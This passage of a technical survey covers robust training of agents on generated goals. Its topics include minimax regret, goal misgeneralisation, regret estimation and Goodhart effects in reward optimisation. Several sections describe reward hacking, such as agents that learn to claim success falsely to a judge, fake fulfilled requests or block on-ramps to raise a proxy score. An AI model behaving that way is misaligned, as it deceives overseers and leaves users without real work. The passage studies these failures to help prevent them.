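Policy A has the higher expected return in training, 0.82 against 0.77, so ordinary training selects it. Minimax regret selects B, whose largest regret is 0.10 against A's 0.50. If the target is 30% environment 1 and 70% environment 2, A scores 0.34 and B 0.59. If the target has the same mix as training, B scores 0.05 less than A.

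A perfect policy would score 0.90 and 0.60 and satisfy both criteria. The criteria give different results only for imperfect policies, so the choice between them determines which mistakes are acceptable when training stops early.

Maximising the lowest return is a more obvious way to be cautious, but it can't distinguish A from B if the range also contains an impossible environment, where every policy scores 0. The lowest return is then 0 for both. Searching for low-scoring environments would also make the agent practise the impossible one, which a search for high regret would skip because even the best policy scores 0 there, so the regret is 0. Very hard environments cause a milder version of the problem with maximising the lowest return.

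*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests this in a maze game by having the training system collect levels with low return instead of high regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the collected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret criterion in 1951. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a training method called PAIRED. A generator builds an environment, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both attempt it. The antagonist stands in for the unknown best policy, so its score minus the protagonist's estimates regret. The generator and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, and the protagonist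 is trained to reduce it. The generator gains nothing from an impossible environment because both agents fail, and it has to build harder environments once the protagonist has mastered the simple ones.

Dennis and colleagues show that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the generated environments are those with the highest regret. In their tests, PAIRED agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random environments or against an adversary that minimised return, and did better in difficult environments they had never seen.

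### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy like A can look excellent throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of one way this happens. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The program-generated levels varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

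This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues separately counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes. The scoring was correct, since the game rewarded only the coin throughout.

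The agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares helped more. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so they hadn't ignored it completely.

CoinRun counts against the view that diverse training goals are enough. The levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, so a general measure of variety would not have revealed the problem. An app-suite agent could fail in the same way if the song it needed was always the first search result in training. It might learn to pick the first result and still get a perfect training score.

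It is also hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

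These experiments used networks trained on arcade-style games, and their designers set up the coincidence deliberately. The results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is among today's language-model agents.

### Making rare situations count

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether training to minimize worst-case regret prevents this failure. It first sorts levels by whether a policy can be optimal for a proxy goal but not for the true goal. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the optimal policies for the proxy are also optimal for the true goal, and the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a policy can be optimal for the proxy and still miss the cheese. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls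 more than $C$ short on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises expected return. Because training is never perfect, the theorem assumes it can return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return in deployment. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy could be within 0.01 of the best return in training but more than 0.5 below the best in deployment. The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy. Which policy it produces depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

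The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. Such a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution of levels in the range. The proof has three steps:

- The deployment distribution is one that an adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment can't exceed the worst case.
- The policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level, and the smallest achievable worst case is zero.
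- The policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that, so its regret in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$.

Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum. The factor $C_{\text{cov}}$ from the earlier coverage bound is no longer needed. It converted an average over training goals into an average over target goals, but a limit on the worst case already limits every average.

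This guarantee is strong, but it assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that the agent can train in them, and that the reward there is right. An imperfect adversary weakens the bound in proportion to its error.

To see how practical methods compare, the researchers built three maze games.

- In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, as described above.
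- In "cheese on a dish", the mouse should find the cheese, which usually lies in the same place as a dish.
- In "keys and chests", the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each one uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the habit wastes time.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from this mix. Robust prioritised level replay draws from the same mix but keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels if they too have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary distinguishing levels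 but couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. One version uses the highest score the agent has achieved there. The other calculates the best score exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

| Game | Share below which domain randomisation fails | Regret-based methods |
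|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All still succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most withstand rarer distinguishing levels |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeds at every positive share tested with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The weakest regret-based method combined level replay with estimated regret. In "cheese on a dish", domain randomisation was less robust even after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

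In line with the theory, an agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels enter the store and gradually fill more of it. The methods in the main experiments all failed when the training mix had no distinguishing levels, because the store had none to collect. ACCEL succeeded even then if its edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze. That version worked because someone had allowed the cheese to move, even though it was in the corner in every level of the original training mix.

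The thresholds are specific to these games and depend on how the agent sees the maze. In "cheese on a dish", the researchers repeated the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input to make the wrong goal easier to learn. With a single channel, domain randomisation was far less prone to failure.

### Spacing training goals closely enough

Besides searching for the worst case, we can limit it by placing training goals so close together that every possible target is near at least one of them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Barreto and colleagues, supplies the theory for tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features. In the app suite, the features might be artists followed, messages sent and money spent, and a vector of weights $w$ would describe how much each matters to a user. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted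 totals of these features under that policy. Multiplying them by a new user's weights gives the policy's value for that user without another run.

An agent that has learned the best policies for several tasks can combine them to act on a new task. At each step, it computes how much reward each policy would earn after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest value. If these values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the learned policies.

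How well that is depends on the nearest trained task. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, measure the distance between tasks $i$ and $j$ by the largest difference between their rewards, $\delta_{ij} = \max_{s,a} |r_i(s,a) - r_j(s,a)|$. A bound follows in a few steps. Scoring the same policy by $r_j$ instead of $r_i$ changes its value by at most $\delta_{ij}/(1-\gamma)$, because the rewards differ by at most $\delta_{ij}$ at each step. Take the best policy for the new task $i$ and score it by $r_j$, which loses at most that much. Replace it with the best policy for task $j$, which can only raise the score. Then score that policy by $r_i$ again, which loses at most the same amount a second time. The regret of trained policy $j$ on the new task is therefore at most

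$$V_i^* - V_i^{\pi_j} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\delta_{ij}}{1-\gamma},$$

and the combined policy can use whichever trained task is closest. If every possible target lies within $\delta$ of some trained goal, the worst-case regret is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, however often users ask for each goal. The Wasserstein bound of Ren and colleagues also rewards closeness, but it limits an average and requires the target distribution.

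Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so no return can exceed 100. If the nearest trained task has rewards within 0.01 of the target's, the agent loses at most 2 in return.

One difficulty is that the number of training goals grows exponentially with the number of features. If each weight needs ten values, two features require 100 goals and six require a million. The distance also works poorly for goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for following all the jazz artists and another gives a reward of 1 for following all the blues artists. The tasks require almost the same skill, but their rewards differ by 1, the maximum, in some states. The bound is then 200, which is more than any policy could lose. A useful covering argument for written requests would need a distance based on skills, such as the comparison of gradients in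 *CompassPlay*, but nobody has derived a comparable guarantee from that.

### Stating a prior over goals

A developer may find the worst case too pessimistic but still have no sample of the target. A third option is to write down a prior, which is a probability distribution over goals chosen before any of them arrive, and maximise the average return under it. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, develops this for agents that first learn from an environment without rewards, then receive a reward function and must act well at once. Researchers usually test such agents by their average return over a set of reward functions, but train them by some other criterion because the test distribution is unknown. Ollivier trains for the average return itself, with a prior $\beta$ in place of the test distribution:

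$$J_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\big[V_r(\pi_{\Phi(r)})\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ compresses the reward function $r$ into a short vector, which the policy takes as input. Without compression, the problem would be easy in theory, since one could compute the best policy for every reward function in advance. With a short vector, the agent must treat some different reward functions alike, and training determines which ones.

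The priors are meant to assume as little as possible. A white-noise prior gives every state an independent random reward. A smooth prior makes rewards similar in states that follow each other. A goal-reaching prior rewards one random state, and a "scattered" prior rewards several, with random weights that can be negative. Ollivier proves that training can optimise the average return directly for these priors and for mixtures of them. He argues that a mixture is most likely to cover the unknown test distribution.

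One of the proofs also shows that an apparently neutral method can contain a guess about the target. Agents that use successor features usually approximate a new reward function by a weighted sum of their features, then follow the best policy for that approximation. On average, this is the best use of given features if the reward functions come from white noise, but it isn't generally the best for other priors, such as goal-reaching. The task generators in the first view also have a prior, though an unstated one, set by what a language model tends to write.

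Training for the average doesn't protect against bad cases. Suppose an agent can enter only one of two rooms and can't tell from its short vector which one holds the reward. Under the prior, the reward has a 51% chance of being in the left room. Always going left maximises the average reward, at 0.51, but gives a regret of 1 whenever the reward is on the right. Choosing each room with equal probability lowers the average to 0.50 but cuts the worst-case regret to 0.5. Ollivier proves that policies trained for the average never need to hedge in this way, because the best policy for each vector is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions that share it. This would change if training also penalised variance.

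These priors also describe user requests poorly. White noise would give each screen in the app suite a value unrelated to the others, which is nothing like what a user wants. A more realistic prior would have to include some assumptions about users, and if those are wrong, the coverage bound applies with the prior as the training distribution.

### Regret has to be estimated

Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly written task, so every practical method has to estimate regret, and the estimate can be wrong. In "Keys and chests", an agent rarely scores well by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest score there is far below the best possible one. Its estimated regret is then low in the levels where it most needs practice. The researchers think ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels made the problem worse, because the method followed the biased estimates further.

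A language-model judge would add errors in the opposite direction. Suppose a task is impossible, but the judge wrongly passes one attempt in a hundred. The highest recorded score is 1 and the average is 0.01, so the estimated regret is 0.99, although the true regret is 0. A search for high regret would keep selecting this task. Training for the worst case can therefore concentrate on tasks the judge scores wrongly, which random selection would pick only occasionally.

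Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, estimate regret for language agents by giving hints. One language model plays two roles. As the designer, it writes a complete environment as a Python program, including the rules and the reward, together with a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the key idea but must not give the exact answer. As the solver, the model attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The estimated regret is the difference between the two average scores:

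$$\hat{r}_{\text{regret}}(e) = \bar r(e \mid \text{hint}) - \bar r(e).$$

In one audio-themed environment, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, which gives an estimated regret of 0.35. The difference is small in environments the solver has mastered, where it doesn't need the hint, and also in impossible ones, where the hint doesn't help. The solver with the hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist, which avoids training another agent.

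The difference can still be a poor estimate of the true regret. It can be too low. If the best policy would succeed 90% of the time and the solver succeeds 10% of the time without the hint and 30% with it, the estimate is 0.2 but the true regret is 0.8. The estimate can also be too high. If an environment requires a random password that only the hint supplies, the estimate is close to 1, but no amount of practice would help an agent without the hint.

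Regret also has a weight of only 0.4 in the designer's reward, with the estimate scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and negative values set to zero. The other 0.6 rewards environments that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time, with less for those outside this range. An environment in this range with zero estimated regret therefore earns more (0.6) than one with the highest possible regret and a win rate far outside it (0.4). This makes SPADE as much a version of the difficulty rule as a test of minimax regret.

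With the full system, training a 30-billion-parameter model on generated games raised its average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of environments. Separate training on generated tool-use tasks raised the same model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9, and its score on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL v4 from 49.0 to 54.7. For tool use, the baselines are the untrained model and other systems' published scores, which come from different training data and test conditions.

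Regret's contribution is harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues tried a different reward for the designer, based on how far the solver's score on an environment departs from its recent average on that type of skill. The result was 55.9, which is 2.4 points lower than with the original reward. But this change replaced the whole reward, including the part for difficulty, so the 2.4 points can't be credited to regret alone. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches of training, apparently because hints misled the solver. Those models still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points, which suggests that other parts of the system produced much of the gain.

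### Someone must choose the possible targets

Training for every plausible target requires someone to decide which targets are plausible, and that choice affects the result. If the opening example had a third environment in which the best policy scores 0.80, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.10, B's largest regret would rise to 0.70 while A's stayed at 0.50. A would then replace B as the minimax-regret choice, even if no user ever made a request from the third environment. A range of targets that is too narrow can leave out the cases that matter, as in the mazes where the cheese never moved. A range that is too broad can make the agent perform worse on the requests users do make, in order to guard against requests that nobody will make.

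People still have to make this choice when a model can write arbitrary programs. SPADE's designer could in principle produce any environment that a computer can run, but a version without source documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The full system draws on mathematics and science texts for its games and on computer code for its tool-use tasks, and people chose the types of skill the games should exercise. For the tool-use experiments, Liu and colleagues also instructed the designer to produce the same family of tasks as the final tests, although they didn't show it any test tasks. A developer who can describe the target that well already has some of the information the second view requires.

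### What caution costs

In the opening example, the cautious policy scores 0.05 lower if the target matches the training mix. That loss is reasonable for a developer who has no idea what users will want, but hard to justify for one who has good evidence that the mix is right. The choice also depends on how harmful failure would be. A developer may accept a lower average to avoid very bad results on payments, but see no reason to do so for playlists.

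Training for the worst case can also fail to protect the agent when requests are ambiguous. Suppose a user writes "return my order", two recent orders fit equally well, and the agent can't ask which one. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.5 for one of the two possible meanings. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is then 0.5 instead of zero, and a policy can achieve that minimum even if its regret is also 0.5 on clear requests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a weaker guarantee for such cases, which allows for the regret that no policy can avoid. A refinement of the criterion, which the paper credits to Beukman and colleagues (2024), would keep reducing regret in other cases once the worst case can't improve.

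Searching for bad cases also takes computing time. In the two cheese games, each training run took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and about 40 with domain randomisation, although both trained the agent on the same number of steps. The extra time came from playing levels only to estimate their regret. SPADE has a similar overhead, because the solver's attempts with hints are used only to score the designer.

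## Fourth view: the danger is optimising the proxy too hard

The fourth view concerns how hard an agent optimises its score on the goals it practises, whereas the earlier views concern which goals it practises. An imperfect proxy can be a good guide early in training and a bad one later, so a developer has to decide when to stop training as well as what to train on.

In an earlier example, training raised an agent's real success rate on the training goals from 40% to 50%, while the share of runs that its judge wrongly passed rose from 2% to 30%. Suppose training continues past this point, where it has still helped, and the agent learns to claim success in cases where it used to do the work. Real successes fall to 35% of runs and false ones rise to 60%. The measured success rate climbs from 80% to 95%, but the true rate is now below the 40% it started at. The goals and the judge stayed the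 same throughout, and the developer would have had a better agent by stopping earlier.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures. In its basic model, someone wants a goal $G$ to be high but can only see a measure $M$, and keeps the options with high $M$.

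When an agent trains on made-up goals, the generator may use a measure, such as a reward for difficulty, to select tasks. If that measure fails, the agent practises the wrong goals. The judge uses another measure to score runs, and the agent earns the wrong rewards if that one fails. These examples show that all four mechanisms can affect either measure.

| Variant | What goes wrong | In selecting tasks | In scoring runs |
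|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | A generator keeps tasks that the solver won in four of eight attempts, though some are much easier or harder than that | A developer keeps the best-scoring of 20 trained agents, which also had lucky scores |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones | Longer tasks are usually more realistic, but the longest are strings of unrelated chores | Detailed reports usually go with finished work, but the longest ones bury a failure |
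| Causal | Raising the measure leaves the goal unchanged | Good task sets mention many apps, so a developer adds app names to every task | Successful runs end by checking the result, so a developer rewards the check, and the agent ignores what it finds |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the measure | A proposer rewarded for resembling a reference problem copies it | An agent reports a payment that it never made |

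The copying proposer is a real case from *CompassPlay*'s experiment with theorems. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story in which officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Any inexact measure produces regressional errors, but they are often mild. Suppose the true success rates of a developer's trained agents vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both are normally distributed, the share of an agent's measured lead over the mean that is real is, on average, the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, or 16/25. An agent that scores 60% therefore has an expected true rate of 56.4%. Choosing a higher-scoring agent still gives a higher true rate on average, so some other kind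 of error is needed to make the true rate fall as the score rises.

### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of language models that answer written instructions. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking every stage of training against human preferences would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as the proxies.

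The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{init}}}\right].$$

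The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence under the root is an average over the new policy's answers, so it is high when the new policy often gives answers that the initial policy rarely gives. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among more answers moves the policy further from the initial one.

With the initial gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

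The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the force that later reverses it, and each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and the gold score there is 1. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives $d = 3.16$ and a gold score of 0.66. The extra 59,850 answers would have cost a third of the gain. (The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.)

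Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal errors, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

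They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence. In their set-up, with or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on the policy's recent answers during training. Suppose training is divided into $k$ equal stretches, with a fresh proxy for each. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, this raises the final score by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2$, four stretches would raise the score from 1.31 to 2.69. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. For the app-suite agent, the remedy would mean collecting new human verdicts as the agent changes and using them to update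 the judge.

These results are several years old and concern single answers from GPT-3 models. The "true" reward came from another reward model, the gold model, so the experiment would have missed the harm from any mistakes that model shared with the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It too relied on a language model for the "truth", using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

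In a milder example, the AgentEvolver agent's score on AppWorld, an independent final test, fell by two points after training that gave heavy weight to labels for individual steps. A two-point drop in one run is weak evidence of a peak in performance.

### Why the true score turns downwards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turn with geometry. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is found by multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results, so every reward function defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures in which return rises fastest. The achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches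 a side, then along that side.

In a simple invented example, an agent has six minutes. Fulfilling a request takes two minutes, and making one look fulfilled takes one. If the agent fulfils $x$ requests and fakes $y$, then $2x + y$ can be at most 6. The judge's score is $x + y$, but users count only $x$, which is the true score. If the agent starts at $x = y = 0$, the judge's score rises most steeply when $x$ and $y$ increase equally. The agent can continue this way until it runs out of time at $x = y = 2$, where the judge's score is 4 and the true score is 2.

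From here the agent can raise the judge's score only by fulfilling fewer requests and faking two more for each one it gives up. The judge's score then rises from 4 to 6, while the true score falls from 2 to 0. The judge's standards stay the same throughout, and a harmless error becomes harmful only because time is limited.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy's direction from the true reward's. If a training step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The true score might fall if this sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

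$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{change in occupancy measure}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \hat R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing any part that affects all policies equally. In the example, the judge's direction is (1, 1) and the users' is (1, 0), so the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The judge's score rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.45 on the second. The rule stops training exactly where the true score starts to fall.

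The rule depends on the developer knowing how wrong the proxy can be. A developer who believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would set the threshold at 0.25, continue along the second stretch and end with a true score of 0. Overestimating the angle is safer but can stop optimisation too early. If users valued all six minutes' work exactly as the judge did, stopping at the corner would leave them with 4 instead of 6. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate method, such as expert judgement. Their rule also requires the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

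The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. Each true reward had a series of proxies at increasing distances from it. The true score fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Given the correct angle, early stopping prevented every such fall, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Most experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early makes sense mainly where a fall would be very harmful.

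### How the size of rare errors matters

In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, choosing a higher-scoring agent always helped on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this depends on the tails of the distributions, or how quickly large values become rare. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$, and study how $G$ changes as one selects the options with the highest $M$ and keeps fewer and fewer of them.

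| True values $G$ | Errors $\xi$ | Effect of ever stricter selection on $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Useful: $G$ keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Eventually useless: $G$ levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Eventually harmful: $G$ rises, then falls back |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than $G$ | Useful: $M$ tracks $G$ ever more closely |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than $G$ | Eventually harmful |

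Under a power law, large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, the density of errors falls as $\xi^{-4}$, and a developer keeps only options that score at least 3. A worthless option, with a true value of 0, needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and an excellent one, with a true value of 1, needs at least 2. Errors above a threshold $x$ exceed it by $x/2$ on average, so the worthless options that pass score 4.5 on average and the excellent ones score 4. Among the options that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse option. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same for every option, so higher scores among those that pass carry no information about $G$.

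A high correlation $\rho$ between $M$ and $G$ over all options gives little protection against harm from strong selection. For the uniform goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that harm can begin once the selected share falls to roughly $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$. That threshold is the top 48% of options for a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99. A developer who picks the best of 100 agents would need a correlation of about 0.99995 to stay within it.

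If errors are independent of $G$, extreme selection in the uniform case can at worst undo its own gains, leaving options about as good as a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which worse options have thicker error tails. In that case, stricter selection makes the expected value of $G$ fall without limit.

Independence is a poor assumption for a judge that only passes or fails runs. Such a judge can overrate a failed run but not a successful one, so its error depends on the true result. The theorems apply more naturally to choosing among many finished agents or task generators than to reinforcement learning, which changes the policy step by step rather than only picking from a fixed pool. The tail condition is most useful as a warning about open-ended scores, such as a bonus for every subtask, where one exploit can score higher than any legitimate run.

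### Staying close to known behaviour

A judge's errors can be rare before training and common afterwards, as with the false successes above, so checking the judge only on early runs is not enough. Fluri and colleagues (2025) made the general point that a learned reward model can have low average error and still lead to high regret.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what early runs can establish if training also limits how far the agent moves from a base policy, which could be the agent before training. They require the proxy reward and the true reward to have a correlation $r > 0$ over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy.

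One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. An agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the cars on the motorway drive faster while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

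Let $J$ be a policy's true return, $\hat J$ its proxy return, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. Each state-action pair that the new policy visits has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. $\chi^2$ is the average of these ratios over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If $r = 0.8$, the proxy return has risen by 2 standard deviations and $\chi^2 = 4$, the true return must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 16$ instead, the true return may have fallen, by at most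 0.5 standard deviations.

This suggests training on the proxy with a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence from the base policy. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, but small changes in actions can lead to very different states over a long run. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ divergence also penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

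The table shows the true reward with each method, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
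| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (same as on actions) | – |

Without a penalty, the agents did much worse than the base policy in every case. The penalty on occupancy prevented this and recovered most of the possible gain in traffic and glucose control, but little of it in the pandemic simulator. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer without the true reward could not have identified this way. The theory recommends a strength based on $r$, which a developer could estimate by having people score a sample of the base policy's runs.

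For an agent in an app suite, the distinction between actions and occupancy matters because one early call can change everything that follows. But if users need a sequence of calls that the untrained agent almost never makes, a penalty on moving away from the base policy discourages the agent from learning that sequence. The bound also doesn't apply to a policy that does something the base policy never does.

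### A small error with a large effect

Optimising a proxy can do harm out of proportion to the proxy's error. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward. From there it can move to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. The agent can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

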